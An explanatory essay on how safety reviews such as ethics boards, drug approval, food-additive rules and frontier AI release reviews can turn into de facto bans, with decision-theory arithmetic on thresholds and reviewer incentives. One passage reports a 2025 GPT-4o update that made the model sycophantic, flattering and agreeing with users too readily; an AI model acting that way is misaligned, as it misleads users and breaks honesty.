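# When safety review becomes a de facto ban, and how to detect it

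## What a safety gate is, and when it amounts to a ban

A safety gate is a review that must approve an activity or product before it may go ahead. Most other safety rules, such as speed limits and liability laws, let people act without prior approval and penalise them later if they break the rule or cause harm. Governments and institutions tend to use gates where a mistake could injure people who had little say in the matter or cause irreversible damage.

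A *candidate* is whatever an applicant submits for review, such as a study, a drug or an AI model. An *acceptable candidate* is one that would do more good than harm if the reviewers approved it, and an *unacceptable candidate* is one that would do more harm than good. The *threshold* is the level of estimated risk, or of evidence, at which the reviewers' decision changes. A gate can stop nearly every candidate even though no law forbids the activity, and it can also let through candidates it exists to stop. Most of the evidence on both faults comes from ethics boards, drug regulators and pre-release reviews of new AI models.

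### Ethics boards, drug regulators and AI release reviews

An ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the number of IRBs at about 2,300 in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Most are at universities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB review of research* (2020), a board may approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. The full board decides by majority vote, at a meeting that must include someone whose main concerns are outside science. The risks to participants must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. When weighing risks, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy.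 Federal inspectors check whether boards follow these rules, but GAO found that the responsible agencies had not assessed how well the reviews protect participants.

Drug regulators decide whether a company may sell a medicine. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and its refusal keeps a drug off the whole national market. The company runs the tests, and the agency's physicians, statisticians and other scientists examine the results. According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, approval means that a drug's benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the patients it is meant for. The same page explains that reviewers may accept risks in a drug for a fatal illness with no other treatment that they would not accept in a drug for a mild one. The agency aims to act on a standard application within ten months, or within six if the drug would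 be a significant improvement.

Reviews before the release of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are the newest and least settled of these gates. Most take place inside the companies, so the applicant and the reviewer work for the same firm. A company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and compares the results with a threshold it set in advance. If the model reaches that threshold, company policy calls for stronger safeguards before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies of this kind, the earliest from September 2023. Nine of the policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.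 Companies are also starting to involve outsiders. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Governments have also begun to examine models before the public can use them. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Later that month, at the government's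 request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), cites this sequence as proof that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center is an advocacy organisation critical of the administration, and it infers the pressure on OpenAI from the sequence of events. Even so, companies that expect trouble if they skip a review will treat it as compulsory, even if it is officially voluntary. Outsiders can hardly check the terms, since the government finalised its framework in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A de facto licensing system is still different from a ban, however, because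 models can get through it, as GPT-5.6 did in twelve days.

### The two kinds of error

Reviewers can approve or refuse, and the candidate in front of them is in truth either acceptable or unacceptable. That gives four outcomes.

| | Acceptable candidate | Unacceptable candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers approve** | Correct approval | False approval |
| **Reviewers refuse, or stop it by delay** | False rejection | Correct refusal |

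A *false approval* is the approval of an unacceptable candidate. A *false rejection* is the refusal of an acceptable one, or a delay that stops it. Statisticians writing about drugs often call these errors Type I and Type II, or false positive and false negative. Chaudhuri and Lo use "Type I error" for approving an ineffective therapy with potentially dangerous side effects, and "Type II error" for failing to approve a safe and effective one. The numbered terms are easy to mix up, and in a test for danger, "false positive" would instead mean flagging something harmless.

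The 1976 American swine flu vaccine is a standard example of false approval. It prevented influenza, but it also caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralyzing nerve disorder, in a small number of recipients, and the epidemic that officials feared never came. Nobody knew of the side effect when the FDA approved the vaccine, so the decision may have been sensible on the evidence available. It still counts as a false approval because the term depends on how the candidate turned out, not on how careful the reviewers were. If the epidemic had come, the same vaccine might well have been acceptable despite the side effect.

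An example of false rejection comes from Henry Miller, a physician who led the FDA team that reviewed human insulin made with genetically engineered microbes. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, quotes his account at length. Miller's team was ready to recommend approval four months after the application came in, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The FDA approved human insulin in 1982, so this delay did little harm, and the story rests on one former official's memory. But it is a clear example of the error, because patients had to wait for a drug that both officials thought acceptable.

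### Why only one of the errors has a face

When a harmful drug reaches the market, the people it makes ill can be identified. Their doctors can connect the illness to the prescription, and they often have lawyers. Reporters can interview their families, and a congressional committee can ask which official signed the approval.

A patient who dies because a useful drug is still under review leaves no such trail. The death certificate gives the disease as the cause. The family has probably never heard of the drug, and even if they have, they cannot know that it would have worked for this patient, since few drugs work in everyone. The deaths caused by a false rejection have to be estimated as the difference between the deaths that occurred and those that would have occurred with the drug. When an ethics board stops a study, the loss is even harder to trace, because the people who would have benefited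 are future patients of doctors who never learned the result.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. A drug that raises the rate of heart attacks by a few per cent also has victims nobody can identify, because heart attacks are common anyway. And patients waiting for a drug can sometimes make themselves visible. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of people with AIDS, who organised and put real pressure on the agency over withheld treatments. Still, when a country approves a drug, researchers can compare the people there who took it with those who did not, which they cannot do within a country that refuses it.

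Sometimes the comparison comes from another country. Metformin, a diabetes drug, was approved in Britain in 1958, in Canada in 1972 and in the United States in 1995, according to *Understanding the benefit of metformin use in cancer treatment*. Doctors were wary of it because a chemical relative, phenformin, had left the market in the 1970s after it was found to cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in some patients. A large British trial later found that obese patients with type 2 diabetes who took metformin had a 33% lower risk of heart attack, according to *A new perspective on metformin therapy in type 1 diabetes*. Americans went without the drug for years, and some of them very likely had heart attacks that it would have prevented, though we cannot identify them. The dates do not show that the FDA erred, because a gap like this can come from a refusal, a slow review or a manufacturer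 who saw no point in applying, which all look the same to a patient.

Mistakes also get corrected faster when their harm is visible. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. After complaints, the company withdrew the update, and it later called the launch "the wrong call". Had OpenAI held back a good update because of the same vague misgivings, no user would have complained and the error would have gone uncorrected. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* concludes that regulators should guard especially against false rejections, because false approvals correct themselves. That is a fair point about most drugs and most software, where the harm starts small and ends when the product is withdrawn. It is a poor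 guide where one false approval could start an epidemic, because the correction would come after the damage.

### Bans that nobody enacted

A *de facto ban* exists when no rule forbids an activity but no candidates, or almost none, get through the gate. It may lack an ordinary ban's date and text, and it may have no legislator who voted for it and can be asked to defend it. The people who run the gate may sincerely deny that it exists. It can take three forms.

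In the plainest form of de facto ban, reviewers refuse everything. This leaves the best evidence because refusals are recorded. An American ethics board that disapproves a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. But boards may also require changes as a condition of approval, and a board that demands a change no researcher could make or afford has effectively refused the study without recording a refusal.

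Reviewers can also block products by never reaching a decision. The European Community had a working law for approving genetically modified crops, yet its approvals stopped between October 1998 and August 2003. The United States and other exporters complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panel found a "general de facto moratorium". According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the panel called it "general" because it covered every application then pending and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it. Five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals by acting or failing to act. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a note from the American Society of International Law, explains that the complaint was about officials no longer applying the approval law, not about the law itself.

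A de facto ban is hardest to detect when people have stopped applying. Applying takes money and time, and a researcher or company that expects a refusal will spend both elsewhere. Suppose an ethics board turns down every study of a certain type for three years. By the fourth year, the researchers who wanted to run such studies have changed topic or moved abroad, and the board no longer receives those applications. Its approval rate for the remaining applications may even rise, and its members may feel they have become lenient. Delays can also drive applicants away, so a de facto ban may begin as a visible pattern of refusals or delays and later leave no decisions to examine.

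### Strict gates and miscalibrated gates

A de facto ban is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose two ethics boards each receive twenty proposals in a year and refuse them all. Every proposal to Board A would infect healthy volunteers with an untreatable disease to answer a trivial question. Every proposal to Board B would ask adults to fill in a harmless questionnaire about a common illness. Board A has made twenty correct refusals and Board B twenty false rejections, yet their annual statistics are identical. The boards differ in their *acceptable share*, the proportion of submitted candidates that are actually acceptable, which cannot be calculated from a count of decisions.

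A string of refusals is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is not a finding by itself. In the WTO case, the panel ruled that officials had caused undue delay in the approval procedures and found fault with the handling of 24 of the 27 products that the complaining countries had named, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by USTR, the American trade office that helped bring the case. The panel established that there was a de facto ban but did not decide whether the crops were safe.

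The main question is whether the gate is *miscalibrated*, meaning that its threshold does not match the relative harm of false approvals and false rejections. Errors alone do not prove miscalibration, because reviewers work with incomplete information, and demanding stronger evidence will usually stop more acceptable candidates along with more unacceptable ones. A well-run gate will keep making both kinds of mistake, in a proportion that reflects how bad each one is, and decision theory can express this balance as a formula. A gate with no false approvals may have achieved that record by making a great many false rejections. If a false approval could kill thousands and a false rejection would cause a few months' inconvenience, those rejections are justified, and the gate is strict without being miscalibrated.

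A safety gate can just as easily be too lenient, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show that it is. Reviewers may be right to approve nearly everything if applicants have already dropped their bad candidates. A drug company, for example, has good reason to abandon a failing medicine before paying for an application. But reviewers may also be tired, short of time or friendly with the applicants, and approve things a careful reader would stop.

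A single gate can be too strict for some products and too lenient for others. The FDA accepts greater risk in a drug for a fatal disease than in one for a minor complaint, because patients with a fatal disease lose far more when a useful drug is refused. An agency that held every drug to the same limit on risk would reject medicines that dying patients had good reason to want and approve others too dangerous for the mild conditions they treat, yet its overall approval rate might look ordinary.

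## How a cautious threshold comes to reject everything

### The cost rule

Decision theory gives a simple rule for setting a reviewer's threshold. Let B be what people lose when the reviewer refuses an acceptable candidate, and H what they lose when the reviewer approves an unacceptable one, both measured in the same unit, such as lives or money. The reviewer does not know whether a given candidate is acceptable, but can estimate the probability p that it is not.

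Approving does damage only if the candidate is unacceptable, so the expected loss is pH. Refusing does damage only if the candidate is acceptable, so the expected loss is (1 − p)B. The reviewer should therefore approve when pH < (1 − p)B. Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + H) < B, and dividing by B + H gives the rule:

approve when p < B/(B + H)

If the two errors are equally bad, H equals B and the threshold is one half, so the reviewer should approve anything that is more likely than not to be acceptable. If H is 10,000 times B, the threshold is a 1 in 10,001 chance of being unacceptable, so the reviewer should refuse even a candidate that they are 99.9% sure is acceptable. Among 1,000 such candidates, about one is unacceptable. Approving them all leads to an average loss of 10,000B, while refusing them all leads to an average loss of 999B.

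The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B, and reviewers' decisions imply a ratio even if they have never thought about one. A board that refuses any study with more than a 5% chance of being unacceptable acts as if a false approval were 19 times as bad as a false rejection. Economists have calculated such thresholds for drug trials from the burden of each disease.

However large H is, the rule approves any candidate whose p is low enough. A gate therefore rejects everything only if every candidate's estimated p stays above the threshold or the threshold is set to zero. This can happen in several ways, and in most of them each reviewer is behaving sensibly.

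### Limits that no test can meet

The cost rule works for single uses of a product as well as for whole products. Let B be the benefit of one successful use and H the harm of one failure. The product is acceptable if its failure rate is below B/(B + H). If a failure is 10,000 times as bad as a success is good, the product may fail up to about once in 10,000 uses.

Suppose testers run n trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This approximation works well once n is above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

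A thousand clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which is 30 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Reviewers need about 30,000 clean trials to show that the rate is probably below the limit. If they only see 1,000, they must reject a product that never fails as well as one that fails once every fifty uses.

| Harm of one failure (H) | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed for the 95% bound |
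|---|---|---|
| Equal to B | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 19 × B | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 100 × B | 1 in 101 | 302 |
| 10,000 × B | 1 in 10,001 | 29,959 |

These numbers are for products with no failures in testing. One failure raises the last row to about 47,000 trials. Even a good product, with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 (a tenth of the limit), has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

Part of this burden comes from the 95% bound, not from the cost rule, which uses the expected failure rate. If reviewers start out regarding every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the expected rate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), and about 10,000 clean trials are enough. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, cuts that to about 5,000. Both are meant to express ignorance, but the first requires twice as much testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator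 Problems* warns about this conflict and adds that 95% bounds adopted out of caution can backfire when they are later used in a decision. It recommends using all the available information and being "candid" instead of conservative.

Other information can make up for a short test. Suppose engineers know that a device can fail only through one defect. About one device design in ten has the defect, and it causes a failure once in 200 uses. Before testing, the expected failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which is too high. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance that this design has the defect falls from 10% to about 0.07%, and the expected failure rate falls to about 1 in 270,000. Reviewers can approve the device after a thirtieth of the testing that the 95% bound would require.

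That calculation depends on knowing how the device can fail. Drug regulators often have this kind of knowledge. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a new medicine's possible injuries are mostly familiar, such as liver damage, and that trials can usually observe them often enough for ordinary statistics to apply. They doubt that this holds for frontier AI, where nobody has a settled list of what could go wrong. Some AI companies have already set thresholds that their own tests could not rule out crossing.

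Anyone can check for this fault before any testing by working out what the reviewers would decide if the results were perfect. If they would still refuse, the testing makes no difference to the outcome.

### Caution at every step of the estimate

Reviewers often cannot measure a risk directly, so analysts estimate it by multiplying several factors. For a pollutant, these might be the amount released, the share that reaches people, and the chance of illness per dose. Each factor is uncertain, and a careful analyst is tempted to enter a high value for all of them.

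A risk estimate might multiply five independent factors, each *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that could be off by some multiple in either direction. If the standard deviation of each logarithm is 1, the 95th percentile of each factor is about 5.2 times its median. An analyst who enters the 95th percentile for all five gets a risk about 3,730 times the median risk. The true 95th percentile of the product is only about 40 times the median, because all five factors are unlikely to be high together. The analyst's estimate is therefore about 94 times the 95th percentile it appears to represent. The chance that the true risk exceeds the estimate is about 1 in 8,500, although the analyst chose a 1 in 20 chance for each factor.

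If the risk limit were 1 in 10,000, that method would pass only candidates with a median risk below 1 in 37 million.

Researchers on environmental risk call this compounded conservatism, or "creeping safety", an alternative name given in Bogen (1994), *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*. Its severity depends on the number of factors and how uncertain each one is. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied the same ratio as the 94 above to simulations in the published literature. The overshoot was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that upper bounds from clean test records compound as well. If a machine has ten parts and each passes 1,000 trials without failing, adding the ten bounds gives an upper bound of 3% on the machine's failure rate, but the correct 95%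 bound is still 0.3%.

The best-known critique, *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986), examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks. If analysts set each of five factors at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. The EPA's analysts went further than doubling. They used data from the most sensitive animal strain, counted benign tumours along with malignant ones, and sometimes assumed that a person spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts tried two plausible values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Standard procedure would have picked the highest. The officials who made the decisions usually saw only the upper bound.

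Analysts overstate some risks much more than others, so their estimates can rank risks in the wrong order. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a chemical A that is truly twice as dangerous as chemical B. If analysts overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If regulators then ban B and people switch to A, more people get cancer. Because analysts use results from the most sensitive species, their estimates also tend to rise with the number of species tested, so a company can make its product look worse by studying it more thoroughly.

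Finkel's *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) was the main reply to these critics. He agreed that cautious assessments distort the ranking of risks and discourage research, but thought the critics' other complaints were exaggerated. Some had claimed that setting five inputs at their 95th percentiles leaves only a 1 in 3 million chance of underestimating the risk. Finkel pointed out that this figure covers only the case where all five inputs are too low at once. He calculated that setting three lognormal inputs at their 95th percentiles puts their product at about its 99.8th percentile, which is very cautious but far less so than the critics' method implied.

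Finkel also showed that a high estimate may be lower than the mean, because a few enormous values can pull the mean above the 95th percentile if the uncertainty is wide enough. For a lognormal risk, this happens once the standard deviation of its logarithm passes about 3.3. In the five-factor example, that standard deviation is only 2.2, so the mean is about 12 times the median and the analyst's estimate is about 300 times the mean. Finkel's result is a good reason to use a high percentile for the whole risk when very little is known, but a much weaker reason to use one at every step, because the estimate then falls below the mean only if each factor passes the 3.3 threshold by itself.

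His other argument is harder to answer with arithmetic. Risk assessments leave things out, and some of the omissions make the estimate too low. For example, they usually assumed that everyone is equally susceptible to a carcinogen, when perhaps 5% of people are about 25 times more susceptible than average. For vinyl chloride, extrapolating from high doses gave a potency nine times lower than the low-dose data did. Overestimates elsewhere in an assessment may happen to offset these underestimates.

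Still, relying on errors to cancel is a poor way to run a gate, because nobody can tell whether they have. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed that scientists report each plausible estimate with its probability and that officials decide on the weighted average. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. Officials who consider a false approval especially bad can then choose a large H. Finkel doubted that anyone can fully separate facts from values like this, and he was right that a mean also reflects a judgement about errors. But the cost rule needs a mean, and caution that is put into H enters only once. When analysts in the five-factor example inflate the mean 300 times and officials then apply a limit based on H = 10,000B, the effect is the same as setting H at about 3 million times B, a ratio nobody chose.

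### Ten reviewers, each with a veto

Suppose an application needs approval from all ten of its reviewers, who might include a statistician, a lawyer and a privacy officer. Each reviewer wrongly blocks only 10% of acceptable applications. If their mistakes are independent, an acceptable application gets past all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty reviewers, the figure is about 12%. The institution therefore rejects most acceptable applications, even though each reviewer would approve 90% of them.

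Extra reviewers catch more bad candidates. If each reviewer wrongly passes 30% of the bad candidates it reviews, two reviewers let 9% through and three let 2.7% through. Further reviewers have few bad candidates left to catch, but each still rejects a tenth of the good candidates that have survived so far.

If half of all candidates are acceptable, the cost rule gives a best number of two reviewers when the two errors are equally bad, six when H is 100 times B, and eleven when H is 10,000 times B. With eleven reviewers, only 31% of acceptable candidates get through. A long chain of vetoes can therefore be right, but only for something very dangerous. An institution that sends a harmless questionnaire through the same chain is making a mistake, which it could find with an easy calculation.

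Real reviewers are not independent, because they read the same documents and often share the same worries. In the extreme case where all ten always agree, they act as one reviewer, and the institution passes 90% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones. The chain then rejects fewer candidates of both kinds than it would with independent reviewers. Applicants fare worst when reviewers look for unrelated faults, because their objections then accumulate.

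### Zero tolerance and better instruments

The cost rule gives a threshold of zero if H is infinite or B is zero. American food law has had a zero threshold since 1958, when Congress passed the Delaney clause. The clause says that no food additive is safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". It applies regardless of the additive's dose or benefits.

This was a reasonable position at the time. Scientists told Congress that they could not determine a safe level for any carcinogen, and the FDA had recently allowed food to contain traces of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. Supporters of the clause also seem to have expected it to affect few substances, according to *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988), a history by a former chief counsel of the agency.

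But in practice, a limit of zero means the smallest amount a laboratory can detect. In 1955, chemists usually reported pesticide residues below 0.05 parts per million as zero. Later methods were more than a thousand times as sensitive. Merrill cites a survey from the early 1980s that found residues of 60 chemicals in 120 foods, 39 of them at levels that the 1955 methods would probably have missed. The clause did not apply to most of these residues because it exempted pesticides on raw crops, but the survey shows how much the instruments had improved. Meanwhile, toxicologists were testing more substances with more sensitive methods and finding more carcinogens. The clause therefore became much stricter over thirty years, although Congress had not changed its wording.

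Officials looked for ways around the clause. By 1988 the FDA had relied on it only four times to keep a substance out of food. Merrill thought the agency was probably readier to call a new additive carcinogenic than a familiar one. A rule that doesn't let officials weigh the size of a risk pushes them to use their judgement elsewhere, in this case on whether an animal test counts. In 1986 the agency tried a more open approach. It approved two dyes for external use, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, after estimating their maximum lifetime cancer risks at 1 in 19 billion and 1 in 9 million. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals in 1987 because the law made no exception for trivial risks.

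The EPA, which regulates pesticide residues in food, lost in the same way. In 1988 it found that four pesticides caused cancer but kept allowing them in some processed foods because it judged the risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, set that decision aside. The judges accepted that the EPA's system might be more enlightened, but held that only Congress could adopt it.

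The ruling threatened far more than four products. GAO's *Options to Achieve a Single Regulatory Standard* (1994) reported that the EPA expected to withdraw about 30 pesticides from roughly 100 uses. The number was so high partly because the EPA's own policy linked its decisions. If the clause ruled out a pesticide in apple pomace, a by-product of processing, the agency would also refuse to allow it on raw apples or license it for use on apples.

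This strictness probably would not have made food safer. GAO cites a National Academy of Sciences committee, which estimated that a zero-risk rule for processed foods and the crops they come from would remove 56% of the dietary cancer risk from 28 pesticides. A negligible-risk rule for all foods would remove 93%, because it would also reach the residues on raw food that the clause did not cover. William Reilly, who headed the EPA at the time of the ruling, warned that more harmful pesticides could replace the banned ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. Environmental groups disagreed and told GAO that the withdrawals could speed up the development of safer products. The question was never settled, because Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in August 1996. Packaging World's *Reason finally overtakes Delaney* (1996)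 describes the new standard as "a reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food.

The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) used it to revoke approval of Red No. 3, a food dye that causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that humans do not have. The agency said that the evidence did not support claims of a risk to people and that it was acting "as a matter of law". Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove the dye. This false rejection does little damage because other dyes can replace Red No. 3, so B is small. A rule that ignores B does more damage with pesticides, where B depends partly on the price of food and the risks of whatever farmers would use instead.

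### When refusing everything is right

When a mistake can't be corrected in time, as with an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, H includes everything people would lose afterwards. The risk also builds up with each approval. If a gate approves 1,000 candidates, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.5%.

As H grows, B/(B + H) shrinks towards zero, so for any p above zero there is some H that makes refusal correct. At p = 1 in a million, H has to be about a million times B. How H compares with the quality of the test then decides whether a gate should refuse everything. Let s be the acceptable share, a the chance that an acceptable candidate passes the test, and e the chance that an unacceptable one does. The reviewers should approve a candidate that has passed only if

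a/e > (1 − s)H/(sB)

Suppose 90% of candidates are acceptable, and a test passes 90% of the acceptable ones and 5% of the unacceptable ones, so that a/e is 18. If H is 100 times B, a/e needs to exceed about 11, and the reviewers should approve whatever passes. If H is 10,000 times B, a/e needs to exceed about 1,111, and they should refuse every candidate, even those that pass, although 90% of all candidates are acceptable. Changing that answer would take a better test rather than more leniency, so the people running such a gate should spend money on tests.

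This reasoning assumes that refusing is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that in the relevant cases every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. He concludes that a strong precautionary principle, which demands regulation even without proof of likely harm, is "literally paralyzing". The cost rule also counts the risk of refusing. Suppose a vaccine has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and withholding it leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally bad epidemic. Approving is right, and the case for it gets stronger if both outcomes are worse, because this adds a hundred times as much to the expected loss from refusing as to the expected loss from approving. An appeal to unlimited harm supports a ban only if refusal does not carry a similar chance of similar harm.

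Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and they say that even if the single accident is worse, that is no reason to inflate the estimated risk. Their argument holds for the pollutants they were writing about, which cause scattered cancers. It is weaker for a disaster that a society could not recover from, because the loss then goes beyond the deaths.

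For frontier AI, people disagree about both p and H. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus, and Carpenter and Ezell note that harms from AI may spread from one system or user to others. With inputs this uncertain, reviewers can use the formula to justify almost any decision, so they should publish the values they assumed.

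Waiting can also be better than approving a product, even when the simple rule favors approval. Suppose a product would bring 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years if acceptable, and would cause an irreversible harm of 50 if not. The chance that it is unacceptable is 10%, which is below the threshold of 10/60, or 17%, so the rule favors approval, with an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If a one-year study would show whether the product is acceptable, reviewers who wait lose a year of benefit but never approve the bad version. Refusing for now is then clearly better, with an expected gain of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

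The result depends on the harm being permanent. If the reviewers could approve at once, spot the problem within a year and withdraw the product after a harm of only 5, the expected gain would be 8.5, and approving would be better than waiting. The result also depends on the study happening. In this example it is worth waiting up to about five and a half years for the answer, but if nobody is looking for one, waiting loses the 4 units and yields nothing. Reviews that decide whether research can go ahead are especially prone to this problem, because the studies they refuse are often the ones that would have supplied the information.

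## Why reviewers drift toward refusal: incentives and experiments

### What each error costs the reviewer

The cost rule assumes that reviewers weigh the harm that each error does to everyone affected. But reviewers also care about their own careers and peace of mind, and a false approval usually hurts them far more than a false rejection because its victims can be identified. Critics of the FDA have long argued that this makes regulators too strict even when they are honest and competent.

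The cost rule can show how strong this effect might be. Suppose either kind of error does society 1,000 units of harm, so the reviewer should approve anything that is more likely than not to be acceptable. The reviewer personally expects 100 units of blame for a false approval and one unit of regret for a false rejection. Using these numbers for H and B lowers the threshold from 50% to 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%, so the reviewer refuses a candidate that is 98% likely to be acceptable. Reviewers don't have to be cynical to act this way, because people naturally give more weight to harms they hear about.

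Reviewers can also ask for another study, which is easier than refusing. The request looks diligent, takes the reviewer little effort and may leave the decision to a successor.

### Reputation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, argues in his history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), that the agency's power rests largely on its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies, courts and Congress. When these groups trust the agency, companies rarely fight it and legislators are more willing to give it new authority. Its officials therefore protect its reputation, and a notorious mistake harms them well beyond the one drug involved.

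The agency's most famous success was a refusal. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the maker of thalidomide for more safety data, and the sedative never reached the American market. Thousands of women who took it in other countries had babies with severe limb defects. In 1962, President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal and Congress strengthened the agency's powers over drugs. Reviewers rarely get credit for a correct refusal, because the harm it prevents is as invisible as the harm a false rejection causes. Kelsey got credit because other countries had approved thalidomide, so people could see the harm she had prevented.

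An agency can also lose respect by being slow. In an earlier statistical study, Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had a wealthier patient organisation and more press coverage. So concern for reputation makes officials sensitive to whichever error their audiences can see, and doesn't always push them towards refusal. They have less to fear from delaying a drug when its patients are poor, scattered or undiagnosed.

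Carpenter also stresses that approval is hard to take back, since withdrawing a drug means admitting a mistake in public. An unsure regulator therefore has a reason to wait for more data. Sometimes waiting is also best for patients, as in the example of the one-year study, but a regulator protecting its reputation will find it attractive even when it isn't. This makes the account difficult to test, because an agency that fears embarrassment will make many of the same decisions as one that sincerely believes false approvals are terrible.

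### Fees, customers and pressure to ship

Some reviewers depend on the people they review. Many American ethics boards are commercial firms that charge for each review, and a company that dislikes one board's decisions can take its next study to another. Drug companies also pay fees to the FDA, which has accepted review deadlines in return, but the companies can't choose a different regulator. At an AI company, the safety reviewers have the same employer as the people who want to ship a product, and the company may lose revenue or its lead over a competitor if the product is delayed.

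Suppose that, in the example above, a commercial board also loses F units in fees and goodwill whenever it refuses a candidate, good or bad. The board then approves when p is below (1 + F)/(1 + 100).

| Cost to the board of any refusal (F) | Board's threshold | Society's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1% | 50% |
| 50 | about 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% |

In the middle row the two pressures happen to cancel, so the board behaves well. In the last row it approves everything, because losing the customer is as bad for the board as the blame for a certain false approval. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a given gate leans toward approval or refusal. That depends on how much blame and how much business are at stake, and outsiders can seldom observe either.

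### The students who played an ethics board

Reviewers may also become stricter when they have nothing to gain or lose. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics board. Each student approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, one at a time. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the unethical share was also a third for the first 96 proposals, then fell in steps to 4.12%, or about three proposals, in the last 72.

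To establish in advance how ethical each proposal was, the researchers wrote 381 of them, had about 360 Americans rate online, on a seven-point scale, whether each experiment should be allowed, and kept 273. One ethical proposal was to ask people to list cities they would like to visit. An unethical one was to ask them to lick a frozen piece of human faeces. In an ambiguous one, scientists would give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching.

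Students who saw fewer and fewer unethical proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones in their last 48 decisions than in their first 48, while students in the other group did not change. The researchers modeled how the change over time varied with the group and the proposal's rating. The coefficient was 5.10 (95% confidence interval 3.09 to 7.10), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The coefficient doesn't convert into a simple number of extra refusals.

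The students should not have changed their standard, because whether a proposal is ethical doesn't depend on the proposals that came before it. Under the cost rule, a real board, where applications may leave things out, should even become more lenient when bad applications become rare. If ambiguous wording is equally common in good and bad applications, the chance that an ambiguous application is bad equals the share of all applications that are bad. If that share falls from 33% to 4%, a board should approve ambiguous applications more readily, but the students approved them less often.

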